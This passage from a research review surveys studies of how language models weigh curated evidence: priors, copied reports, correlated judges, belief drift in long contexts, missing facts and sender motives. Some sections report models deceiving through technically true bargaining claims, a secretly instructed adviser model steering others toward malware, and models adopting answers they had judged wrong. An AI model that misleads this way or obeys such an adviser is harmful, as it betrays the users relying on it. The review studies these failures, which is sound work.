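The derivation assumes that each answer contradicting a hypothesis lowers its log-likelihood by a fixed amount. Every example fits the persona and contradicts the alternative, so a Bayesian's evidence for the persona would grow in proportion to N. The derivation also assumes, based on earlier measurements, that a model's surprise at the nth example, above some minimum, falls as A / n^α. Summing these terms over N examples gives approximately γN^(1−α), where γ = A / (1−α).

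The formula also predicts how many examples it takes to switch the model's behavior. The model's log-odds cross zero at N = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)) examples. Probability changes fastest around that point, so a few more examples can suddenly change what the model does.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behavior on data held out from the fitting. The researchers also pushed the model's activations toward or away from each persona, which adds a constant to the log-odds. They held out some strengths of this push but no numbers of examples, so the test is easier than it sounds and doesn't show that the formula would extend to a longer context. They also don't give a fitted value of α in the text, so it's unclear how far the model departs from Bayes' rule.

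A good fit does not prove that the model is updating a belief either. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (*Belief or Circuitry?*, 2026) fitted a similar formula to Llama 3.1 8B as it predicted the next word in walks across a hidden network of words. They found signs that the model had both inferred the network's overall structure and copied word pairs it had seen earlier. They interpret α as the diminishing return from correlated observations. A Bayesian should discount such observations too, so an α above 0 is an error only when the examples are independent.

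### A prior that counts for too little

In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) alter the prior term of Bayes' rule. In one of their examples, a model must calculate 4 × 28 + 15, and a calculator reports 137 instead of the correct answer, 127. The model has to weigh the report against its own view of the problem.

Before showing a value, the researchers measured the probability that the model would give it as the answer. After showing it, they measured the same probability again. They compared the reported value with the correct one and found that the results approximately fit this formula:

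log-odds after the report = w × log-odds before the report + push from the report

For a Bayesian, the *prior weight* w is 1. The push depends on the source's reliability and on how likely the source is to make this particular mistake:

push = log(r / (1 − r)) − log k

where r is the chance that the source is right and k is the chance that, when wrong, it reports this value. Suppose a calculator is right 99% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over 100 wrong values. The push should be log 99 + log 100, or about 9.2. The measured push was between 7 and 36, depending on the model, so the lower values would be reasonable for a good calculator and the highest would not be reasonable for any real source.

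To estimate w, Kawada and Kellis gave each model different wrong values for the same problem and checked how strongly its final log-odds depended on its initial ones. On arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models tested. It was lower when a tool returned the value (0.00 to 0.44) than when a user stated it (0.30 to 0.85). Gemma 4 E4B's prior had no effect on its final log-odds when a tool returned the value.

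A model with a low w can still accept mistakes much more readily when it already finds them plausible. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65.4% of the time, compared with 6.4% for similar wrong values. A Bayesian would also accept plausible values more readily, so this pattern alone is not a fault.

Discounting the prior may even make a model more accurate. On 77% to 96% of the eligible problems, depending on the model, the model's most common wrong answer had a higher prior probability than the correct one, often by a wide margin. These priors came from answers given immediately, before the model worked through the problem. Giving them full weight would often favor a wrong answer, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that incoherent updates can be more accurate.

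### One update under three rules

The drug from the earlier examples has a 0.7 chance of a favorable trial if it works and a 0.3 chance if it does not. A reader gives it a 10% chance of working, which is −2.20 in log-odds. One report then describes four randomly chosen trials, all favorable. Each adds 0.85 to the log-odds, as before, so together they add 3.39.

For the diminishing-returns rule, assume that α is 0.3 and that a single trial counts fully. Four trials then count as 4^0.7, or 2.64. For the discounted-prior rule, assume that w is 0.4 and that the report's push equals the correct 3.39.

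| Rule | Calculation | Final log-odds | Probability that the drug works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | −2.20 + 4 × 0.85 | 1.19 | 77% |
| Diminishing returns | −2.20 + 2.64 × 0.85 | 0.04 | 51% |
| Discounted prior | 0.4 × −2.20 + 4 × 0.85 | 2.51 | 92% |

The two alternatives err in opposite directions here. Diminishing returns reduce how much a large body of evidence can mislead the reader, but don't change the effect of a single trial. Discounting the prior matters most when the reader had good reason for doubt, and has no effect when the reader started at 50%.

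Discounting the prior also makes the order of messages matter. The first message becomes part of the prior for the second, so its effect shrinks too. Suppose a reader with a w of 0.4 starts at 50% and receives two independent messages of equal strength, one adding 2 to the log-odds and the other subtracting 2. If the favorable message comes first, the final log-odds are 0.4 × 2 − 2 = −1.2, or 23%. In the other order they are +1.2, or 77%. A Bayesian would finish at 50% either way. Kawada and Kellis found that later messages weighed more, but for most models the second message reduced the first's effect by less than the formula predicts.

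### Checking an answer without using the check

A wrong proposal should stop influencing a model once the model finds the mistake. Kawada and Kellis tested this with logic puzzles in which a set of yes-or-no variables must satisfy many short conditions. Finding a solution is hard, but checking a proposed one takes only a pass through the conditions. They gave twelve models puzzles with proposed solutions that each broke at least one condition.

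The researchers asked twelve models only whether a proposed puzzle solution was valid, and let them work through it. Eleven models rejected 90% to 100% of the bad solutions, and Llama 3.1 8B rejected 73%. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the same models to solve the puzzles and supplied the same bad solutions. The models gave 93% to 100% of the solutions they had rejected as their own answers. Qwen3-32B did so with every bad solution, although it had rejected all of them when checking.

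The results were similar for science problems, including electrical circuits and DNA sequences. In the 18 combinations of model and problem type where the checking results were informative, models adopted between 42% and 99% of the wrong answers they had rejected, and the rate was above 80% in 13 of them. The exception was a simple DNA task in which the model could compare two strands letter by letter. In that task, correctly rejecting an answer did make the model less likely to adopt it.

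Kawada and Kellis explain this by adding a term to the push from the report. The term is the model's log-odds that the answer is valid when it checks the answer, multiplied by a *recruitment gain*, which is the weight that check gets in the decision. For a Bayesian with an accurate and independent check, the gain would be 1. For the logic puzzles it was about 0. For arithmetic it was mostly between 0.08 and 0.57, so the models made some use of what they could check.

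The models may simply not have run the check while solving. They could use up to 4,096 tokens of working on the science problems, but ten of the twelve typically used 33 or fewer. Gemma 4 31B used more, and its rate of adopting wrong answers fell from 45% in the shortest third of its responses to 21% in the longest third.

Evidence from the models' activations suggests that this account is incomplete for some of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found activations that distinguished valid from invalid answers, but altering them barely changed the model's decision. Similar changes did affect the decision of a Gemma model.

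A model can also return a bad solution without believing it. The smallest model, Ministral 3B, solved only 2.6% of the puzzles unaided, so it may have had no better solution to return. This explanation is weaker for the easier science problems.

### What carries over to true statements

In these experiments, Kawada and Kellis supplied a proposed answer that could be wrong, as did Kim and colleagues in their tests with false explanations. A curated context instead supplies true facts and usually leaves the reader to draw the conclusion. Nobody has shown that w is also below 1 when the evidence is a set of accurate facts. If it is, one-sided facts would be especially effective against well-founded doubts. They would have no such advantage on a question where the model had no prior view, such as whether an unfamiliar supplier delivers on time.

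The checking result also has to be adapted to curated contexts, where the useful check is whether the facts together support the conclusion or whether someone has slanted them. Models might recognize a slant and still not correct for it. *Cherry-pick Override* offers a hint of this, since two models often called evidence two-sided after giving a one-sided verdict on it.

In another experiment by Samanta and colleagues, closer to the subject of this report, simulated patients described their symptoms accurately, exaggerated them, played them down, or insisted on their own diagnosis. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models assigned a probability of about 80% to the patient's true style, but their judgments of how urgently the patient needed care did not reliably improve. Adding the inferred style to the question reduced the error for several of the medium and large models, which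 suggests that they had the information but did not fully use it until it was stated in the question.

### A bad rule or a wrong assumption

A model can reach the wrong belief from curated facts in two ways. It may combine its prior and the evidence badly, or it may combine them correctly while making a wrong assumption about how the sender chose the evidence. Return to the advocate who shows three favorable trials out of ten whenever three exist. The table starts from a 50% prior and compares the readers from that example with readers whose updates are half the proper size:

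| | Assumes a random choice of trials | Allows for the advocate's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size updates | 93% | 62% |
| Half-size updates | 78% | 56% |

The reader who wrongly assumes a fair sample and also updates too little ends up at 78%, closer to the truth than the reader who makes the same assumption but updates perfectly. So a more Bayesian model is not always harder to mislead with selected facts. If larger models update more fully but still assume a fair sample, they could move further from the right answer.

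Coherence tests can miss a reader's failure to account for selective presentation. A reader who goes from 50% to 93% has followed Bayes' rule exactly, given the likelihood ratio it assumed. Tests can also make a correct reader look wrong. If a researcher calculates the expected update as if the trials were a random sample, a reader who correctly stops at 62% will seem to have updated by only 19% of the proper amount, measured in log-odds.

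The likelihoods that Imran and colleagues used differ in this respect, because a language model's probability for a sentence is the probability that someone would write it. In principle, it already reflects people's choices about what to mention. But it reflects the choices of typical writers rather than those of an advocate, unless the context describes the advocate.

The martingale test can detect a wrong assumption about selection, but it can't identify that assumption as the cause. A reader who mistakes the advocate's trials for a random sample starts at 50% and ends at 90% on average, across all the sets of results the advocate might have. This drift is large and predictable, even though the reader applies Bayes' rule correctly at each step, but to the wrong likelihoods.

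The low prior weights Kawada and Kellis measured are open to the same question. Their Bayesian benchmark has a slope of 1 only if the source is equally likely to make each mistake shown. But a mistake the model finds plausible may also be common among other sources. A report of a common mistake is weaker evidence than a report of an odd one, because k is larger. A perfect Bayesian who believed this would show a w below 1. If that explained the low weights, w should be lower for users than for calculators, since people are more likely to make humanlike mistakes. All nine models showed the reverse, which points to a faulty rule as at least part of the cause.

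An experiment could separate errors in applying Bayes' rule from errors in judging how the evidence was selected. Besides its prior and posterior, the model would give the probability that this advocate would show these three trials if the drug works, and the probability if it does not. If the posterior does not follow from the prior and these two likelihoods, the model updated incorrectly. If it does follow, but the likelihoods are those of a random sample, the model did not account for the advocate's selection.

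## Repeated evidence and long contexts

A reader could add up the evidence from the drug trials because the trials were independent, but the documents in a model's context often aren't independent. Three newspapers may print the same news agency story, and three research papers may describe the same clinical trial. Even if each document is accurate, a reader who counts all three as separate evidence will become too confident.

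### What a second report is worth

Suppose a news agency reports that a factory will close, and such a report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a reader who thought the closure 50% likely should now think it 75% likely, a gain of 1.10 in log-odds. Two newspapers then reprint the story without checking it. They would have done so whether or not it was true, so each reprint has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence. A reader who mistakes the three stories for independent reports gains 3.30 in log-odds and ends up at odds of 27 to 1, or 96%.

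A reprint adds evidence if the newspaper checks the story first. For example, if a newspaper reprints 90% of the agency's true stories and 60% of its false ones, a reprint has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. It raises the odds that the story is true from 3 to 4.5, and the probability from 75% to 82%.

Reports can also share a source without copying one another, as when three reporters interview the same witness. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, worked out the exact value of such reports in a simple case. A source is right or wrong about a yes-or-no question, and three reports pass on its answer, each with its own chance of error. Any single report is right 65% of the time. If all three agree, they are worth the following:

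| Correlation between the reports' errors | Number of independent reports they are worth | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (copies) | 1.00 | 65% |

Additional reports quickly lose value because they can only establish what the source said. At a correlation of 0.3, the source is right 75% of the time, so reports from it can't raise the reader's accuracy above 75%, and three are enough to reach 74%.

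### Copies, paraphrases and papers from one trial

Near-copies are common in the news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched a sample of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and matched 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. Most of the copies came from news agencies, papers with the same owner, or syndication. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out most of the archive and so missed many matching articles.

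They then tested whether models count copies as confirmation. They showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, presented as reports from invented outlets. In one version, a note said that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. The models accepted the claims at these rates:

| What the model saw | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
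| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three different wordings from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies from three outlets, with the note | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

The claims were false, but the models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so the results show how repeated reports affect acceptance rather than how well models detect lies. Copies strongly swayed the two smaller models. Llama was swayed only when the copies carried different outlets' names. Ten identical reports persuaded both smaller models less often than three did. For the two Gemini models, the rise in acceptance from one report to three copies was too small to rule out chance, though Flash already accepted nearly every claim after one report.

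The note had no significant effect on Llama or phi4, but Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to it. Gemini accepted 64% of claims backed by a single report. Three copies of one story should count as much as one report, but with the note, Gemini accepted none of the claims. Allowing only "true" or "false" as answers exaggerates this difference. When Gemini could also answer "unsure", it did so for 89% of claims backed by a single report and for all the claims with the note.

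Paraphrases are harder to recognize as copies. In Naphade's study of contested questions, paraphrases of a single opposing document changed a model's first answer 70% to 77% of the time, compared with 63% to 68% for distinct opposing documents. All four models changed their answers more often for the paraphrases, but this difference appeared only as the number of documents grew. With one or two documents, Llama 3.1 70B changed its answer more often for distinct ones. Paraphrases also had less influence when the context began with one document on each side.

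Naphade concludes that the models mistake repetition for consensus. Clearer writing may explain part of the difference, because a language model wrote the paraphrases, while the distinct documents were paragraphs from web pages. One of these paragraphs, counted as evidence about the diamond industry, is only a bibliography entry. Having the same model rewrite the distinct documents would remove this difference in writing.

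In medicine, two papers can report different results from the same patients. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested how language models handle this in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, using passages from real publications. In one case, about the migraine drug erenumab, the model first receives the main report of a trial called STRIVE, then either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial, ARISE.

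When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 which of the two additions came from an independent study, it correctly chose ARISE in all ten attempts. But when they asked it in separate conversations to combine the main STRIVE report with the later STRIVE analysis, it wrongly marked the analysis as independent corroboration in all five attempts. The same thing happened with an asthma drug and a kidney treatment. The model did not make this mistake with literal repeats.

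A second paper from the same trial can add useful detail and so justify more confidence, but counting it as another study is an error. In two further cases, the researchers supplied trial identifiers and told the model to combine the evidence by trial. GPT-5.5's errors fell from four in five attempts to none, and it still gave the independent trial full weight. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, made the error every time with or without this help.

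Kawada and Kellis found that most models discount exact repeats more heavily than their formula for single messages predicts. But exact repeats are the easiest kind of dependence to detect. Different wording, outlets or results can hide a shared origin, and GPT-5.5 overcounted such evidence even when it could identify the shared origin on request.

### Telling a model to count each source once

Shao and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, instructing the model to count each source once, on 2,976 cases. Each case had two sources, with three reports from each. The prompt stated how reliable the reports were, how strongly they depended on each other, and which ones shared a source, so each case had an exact Bayesian answer.

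Without the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within 0.001 of the exact answer in all but three of their 5,952 responses. Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted, giving three copies the weight of about 2.9 independent reports. GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight and often repeated the starting probability.

The researchers then told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. When the reports were copies, this reduced Haiku's typical error (root mean square) from 18 percentage points to 3. When the reports shared a source label but had unrelated errors, the instruction made the models discard two useful reports out of every three. Haiku's error rose from 12 points to 21, and Opus and Sol went from almost no error to 21 points. Luna's error fell slightly, from 28 points to 25.

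A gentler note said that copies add nothing but that different reports from one source may add something. It did almost no harm in any condition, but it corrected Haiku's overcounting of copies much less than the strict instruction did. *Copies or Sources?*, which Shao and colleagues also cite, reports that statements about where documents came from weakened the effect of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds.

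Opus and Sol did so well partly because the prompt gave them every number they needed. In a follow-up that described the dependence only in words, Opus matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435. They couldn't be expected to match it every time without the numbers, but ordinary documents usually give readers even less information.

### Agreement among models

The same problem arises when several models give the same verdict. Developers often use language models as judges, asking them which of two answers is better and trusting the verdict more if several agree. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often such judges make the same mistakes. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two styles of prompt each. Across 1,133 pairs of answers, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206.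 A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5

The formula describes how much averaging the judges' votes reduces random error. It shows that adding judges soon brings little benefit. With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth fewer than five independent ones. The formula does not predict how often the majority is right, and it does not mean that three or four of the judges could replace all ten.

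The more accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their agreement therefore adds little to the verdict of any one of them. They were still the better panel, with an average accuracy of about 92%, compared with 63% for the ten open-weight judges, and their majority was right 93% of the time.

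Treating correlated votes as independent can also change the result of a comparison. In up to 28% of the panels Hossain and colleagues drew, a test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference, but a test that counted each pair of answers once did not.

These judges shared errors even though nobody had tried to mislead them. When models all read the same curated context, as the groups that judged the PHEME rumors did, that context is another source of shared error.

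### Beliefs that shift over long contexts

A context can also change a model's views gradually, through a long discussion or a whole book. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* measured this in three stages. The researchers first asked a model a question, then had it talk or read at length, and finally asked the same question again. They recorded the position the model chose and, separately, what it did in a related task. The table gives the share of each that changed:

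| Model and activity | Stated belief changed | Action changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5, reading | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| Grok-4, reading | 27.2% | 23.3% |

The 54.7% figure for GPT-5 comes from ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and about whether to answer potentially unsafe requests. The debates were meant to persuade. The prompt told each model that its opponent held the opposing view and invited it to argue for its own, and the researchers chose questions on which the models started out disagreeing. GPT-5 changed its stated belief 72.7% of the time in a version where the other model was told to persuade with facts, data and research, though nobody checked whether those facts were true.

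Grok-4's 27.2% figure comes from a reading test with no opponent. The model read up to 80,000 words from one of 14 political texts, then answered 51 questions on policies such as gun control and rent control. Seven texts were conservative, including Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* and the policy program *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, and seven were progressive, including Karl Marx's *Capital* and a 2010 speech by Bernie Sanders. Grok-4 changed its position on an average of 34% of the questions after reading a conservative text and 20% after reading a progressive one. The models mostly leaned progressive initially, which left more room to move in a conservative direction.

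AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by the lead researcher, Jiayi Geng, classes the reading as non-intentional because the task did not target the beliefs being measured. However, the texts are mainly works of political argument, and many were written to persuade. The researchers did not check them for accuracy, so the result does not show how far true statements alone would shift a model's beliefs. Grok-4 only read the texts in its context, and its weights did not change, although Geng's summary describes it as having been "trained" on them.

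Other features of the experiment make it hard to tell whether the models' beliefs had changed. The reading prompt called for a summary of the parts that "fully capture the spirit of the document", which may have encouraged a model to keep speaking for the author. The main comparison was with the model's earlier answer rather than its answer after reading a neutral book of the same length, so some of the changes may have been unrelated to politics.

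A follow-up tested whether the relevant passages were responsible for the changed answers. On ten selected topics, conservative texts changed 90% of Grok-4's answers. The figure was still 90% when a placeholder replaced the 200 sentences most closely related to each topic, so Grok-4 could pick up the text's outlook without its main arguments on the topic. It was also 90% when Grok-4 read only the 50 most relevant sentences. Either the general outlook or the specific arguments seem to have been enough to change its answers.

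The model's actions are also a rough measure of its beliefs. In one task, the model handled applications at a border checkpoint and turned away an applicant whose documents were missing. An automated judge counted this as support for stricter immigration controls, though an official who favored more immigration might have done the same.

### The same answer, held more or less firmly

A belief can also change without changing the current answer. Suppose two people start with a uniform prior over a coin's chance of landing heads. One sees 1 head in 2 tosses, and the other sees 20 heads in 40. Both now put the chance of heads at 50%, but after one more head, the first should move to 60% and the second only to 51%. The second person's belief has more *weight*, meaning that it is based on more evidence.

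Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured how firmly models held beliefs about coins. They gave a model either a full record of 64 tosses or just the number of heads and tails, which contains the same evidence about the coin. They then picked cases where the two versions led to estimates within two percentage points of each other, and added the same 16 new tosses to both.

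Only one of the six models tested this way moved by the same amount after the summary as after the record. Four moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary, so their answers after the summary were less firm. Qwen3.8-27B moved 2.5 times as far after the record.

To express weight as a number of tosses, Li and colleagues used this formula:

weight = number of new tosses × (effect of the old evidence / effect of the new evidence)

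Each effect is the change in the final estimate per unit increase in the share of heads in the old or new tosses. For a Bayesian who has seen 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, the effects are 0.78 for the old tosses and 0.195 for the new, so the weight of the old tosses is 16 × 0.78 / 0.195 = 64. If a model's effects for the same tosses are 0.5 and 0.4, the weight is only 16 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 20.

Across two ways of asking the question, nine open-weight models gave 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when presented as a record, and of 9 to 151 when presented as a summary. Larger models came no closer to 64 than smaller ones. In several models, 16 new tosses moved the estimate about twice as far when given as a count as when listed one by one.

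These differences affect how easily later evidence can mislead a model. Suppose a model has seen 64 tosses, half of them heads, and someone then shows it 16 more that are all heads. If its new estimate is an average of the old and new evidence according to their weights, it will be:

| Weight of the first 64 tosses | Estimated chance of heads |
|---|---|
| 9 | 82% |
| 64 (correct) | 60% |
| 151 | 55% |

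If a model holds a belief too weakly, it will abandon it for whatever the latest documents suggest, even if someone chose them selectively. Holding a belief too firmly makes the model resist correction, which is a problem if the first documents were one-sided. Long-running AI agents often replace their earlier context with a summary to save space, and this could make an agent hold a belief more or less firmly without changing its current answer.

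The newest commercial models did better on average. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the 64 tosses a weight near 64 both as a summary and as a record, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of a record. Reasoning also helped. When Li and colleagues let three of the open-weight models reason first, the models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then gave the 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67 in either form, but they used the written total even when they had miscounted.

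## Allowing for the sender's motives and for what was left out

A reader who knows the sender's rule for selecting facts can correct for it exactly, but documents rarely include that rule. Usually the reader has to notice that facts are missing, work out why the sender chose the ones included, and adjust the conclusion for both. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues) gives the example of an investigator, paid by a drug company, who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. This report will mislead a reader who never wonders about the other patients, one who wonders about them but assumes the investigator is neutral, and one who suspects a slant but recommends the drug anyway.

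*Vigilance* means deciding how much to believe a message based on the sender's competence, interests and intentions. It differs from distrust because a vigilant reader also gives more weight to a reliable sender.

### Noticing what is missing

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and sets of changes to software. The F1 score used reaches 100% only if a model lists every missing line and nothing else. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with 71.2%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 69.6%, and no model scored above 40% on the software changes.

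Models found added lines much more easily than missing ones. When the researchers inserted stray lines from the Harry Potter books, the three models they tested scored nearly 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on software changes. Marking each missing line with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average. Fu and colleagues suggest that gaps are hard to detect because attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier text, has nothing to act on where text is absent.

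These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the task differs from reading a curated context. The models were given the complete original, so an ordinary file-comparison program could have found every gap. A reader of curated context has no original and must infer from general knowledge that something is missing. A model's AbsenceBench score, whether low or high, therefore does not show whether it would ask about unreported drug trials.

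*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) comes closer by testing AI-written clinical notes that are missing facts rather than lines, with no answer key for the judge. In one case, a model that judged each note as a whole passed all three versions of the note. A system that checked fact by fact found something missing even from the supposedly complete version, and a physician reviewing it blind agreed. The paper also cites work in which a reviewing model could only generate questions about omissions it could name. It might therefore help to list what a full account should contain, such as the number of trials, before reading the documents, because checking for a specific item is easier than checking whether anything is missing.

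A model may also overlook missing facts because it does not account for how its evidence was gathered. Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, propose this as a general explanation for many biases. They argue that models use the information in a sample well but almost entirely ignore where it came from, so they treat a biased sample as a fair one. Of the five symptoms predicted in the paper, three have repeated support across studies: accepting invalid information, overcounting redundant information and neglecting base rates. The other two, relying on raw frequency and drawing the wrong conclusions from grouped data, are mainly predictions.

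The theory describes naive updating well, but it goes too far in claiming that neural networks cannot monitor or correct for the origin of their information. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, the strongest models discounted copied reports almost perfectly when the prompt stated how the reports were related. Those models could use information about where evidence came from, at least when the prompt gave it in full.

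### Judging the sender's motives

In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on whether models allow for a sender's motives. The first was a game in which two players see images of blue and yellow circles and estimate how many more there are of one color than the other. One player has easy images, and the other has hard ones with the same answers. The player with the hard images guesses and then sees a number, which is either the other player's advice or that player's actual answer, seen without the other player knowing.

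GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both moved their answers less toward another player's advice than toward an answer they had spied. They also moved more when the rewards favored cooperation over competition. Step-by-step reasoning made them move further after both advice and spying, and in three of four cases they went more than 60% of the way to the other player's number. People moved 34% of the way after advice and 37% after spying. The experiment varies how information reached the reader, but it has no exact answer for how far the reader should move.

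The second experiment did have a mathematical benchmark. Someone recommends a product, and the model rates the product's quality. The speakers ranged from a stranger to a romantic partner, and their reward for the recommendation ranged from $0 to $1,000. The benchmark assumes that a speaker values an outcome as follows:

value to the speaker = λ × listener's gain + (1 − λ) × speaker's gain

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). Suppose a good product gains the listener $100, a bad one loses them $100, and λ is 0.5. With a commission of $50, recommending the bad product is worth 0.5 × −100 + 0.5 × 50 = −$25 to the speaker, so the speaker will probably recommend only good products. With a commission of $150, it is worth +$25, so the speaker has reason to recommend both, and the recommendation is weak evidence of quality. A vigilant listener considers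 these incentives when inferring quality from a recommendation.

Wu and colleagues asked each model how trustworthy the speaker was and how attractive the reward was, then used the answers to calculate how the model should rate the product. The correlation between the calculated rating and the model's actual rating was 0.91 for GPT-4o and between 0.79 and 0.88 for three other large models. It was about 0.7 for the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when it received the recommendation itself, but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received it.

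These correlations show that most of the large models adjusted in the right direction, but not whether they adjusted by the right amount. The task also made motives easy to notice, because each model rated all 16 combinations of speaker and reward in a single conversation.

In the third experiment, three models read transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. The correlations fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Reminding the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations only to between 0.03 and 0.31. The models followed the benchmark more closely for short transcripts than for long ones, so other details may have distracted them from the motive.

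The fall in correlation may overstate how much vigilance the models lost. Every channel was paid to promote its product, so incentives may have varied little, which tends to weaken a correlation. Wu and colleagues also note that the models may have considered the speakers' competence, which the benchmark does not account for.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Skepticism*, adapted the same three experiments to language teaching and report a correlation of 0.958 with human judgments. Their method adds a prompt telling the model to consider whether it is seeing deliberate teaching and what the rewards are, which supplies much of the vigilance the test is supposed to measure. They also count it as a success that models revised their answers less after a teacher's deliberate correction than after accidentally seeing the teacher's own translation. If the teacher means well, it would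 often make more sense to revise more after the correction, because information chosen to help the reader can be more informative than information seen by chance.

### Suspecting a slant and following it anyway

A model can recognize a problem with its evidence and still base its answer on that evidence. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models on medical abstracts with *spin*, which presents equivocal trial results as positive. Like curated context, spin can mislead without a false statement. The models were more susceptible to spin than human experts and carried it into plain-language summaries, although they could generally recognize it when asked. Suitable prompts reduced the effect.

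*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found a similar gap using false statistics. When six models reviewed a claim by itself, all of them criticized it every time. When the claim came from one of four sources, that source was nearly as influential with an impossible statistic as with a valid one. Only the models that reviewed the claim by itself were told to carry out a statistical review, so the task may explain part of the gap, along with the number of sources.

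The clearest evidence comes from *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026). Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, worked on three tasks with advice from GPT-5: finding a safe game download among real malware sites, choosing the best online listing without falling for a scam, and picking the one proposed code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 had the right answer and secret instructions either to help or to mislead.

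Malicious advice lowered the success rate by 40.6 percentage points on average, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9 points. Robinson and colleagues then repeated the tasks and asked the models to rate the advised action from −1 (harmful to the goal) to 1 (best possible). Malicious suggestions averaged −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54, so the models could tell them apart when asked. The researchers conclude that the models trusted the adviser naively. Similarly, the models that Kawada and Kellis tested adopted puzzle solutions they could recognize as wrong.

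The malicious adviser was free to lie, so this experiment does not show how models respond to a sender limited to the truth. Asking for a rating may also prompt a check that the model would not otherwise make. If so, the models failed to form a judgment, rather than forming one and ignoring it.

### Bargaining and persuasion games

In games where one model informs another, researchers can observe whether the receiver acts on what it is told. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of copies of the same model haggle over groceries. Each side had a private limit, the most the buyer would pay or the least the seller would accept. In some games, one side knew both limits, while the other knew only its own and the range that contained its opponent's.

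Another model scored each player from 0 to 4. Across five models, the informed players averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, where 1 means misleading but technically true and 2 means withholding information without lying. The uninformed players averaged between 2.3 and 2.7 for credulity, where 2 means evaluating claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them. The uninformed players were therefore mildly credulous toward players who often used true statements to mislead.

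Uninformed buyers were credulous but still bargained well. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, they got 70% of the available gain and informed sellers got only 29%, the opposite of what game theory predicts. The researchers found that informed players moved toward ambitious opening offers from opponents who did not know how far they could push. A good result in a negotiation is therefore poor evidence that a model saw through the other side's claims.

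*Verification Required* (2026) studied senders who try to persuade a receiver under different rules. Disclosure rules largely stopped senders from inventing facts, but the senders switched to revealing only favorable attributes. One Gemini model omitted so much that receivers became more pessimistic and it persuaded them less. Unraveling depends on receivers drawing unfavorable conclusions from silence, so model receivers sometimes do this. The strongest senders tended to be weak receivers, and even strong players fell well short of the best available strategy.

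Other games test receivers under more explicit rules. *Information Bargaining* (2025) screened five models on 62 persuasion settings with known theoretical solutions. Only o3 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the theory closely enough for the researchers to use them. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had models act as the court in criminal trials from London's Old Bailey. When the pieces of evidence were roughly independent, large models' beliefs correlated moderately with an approximate Bayesian calculation. But the court eventually saw all the evidence, and only the order changed, so the models did not have to allow for anything withheld.

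### Changing only the selection rule

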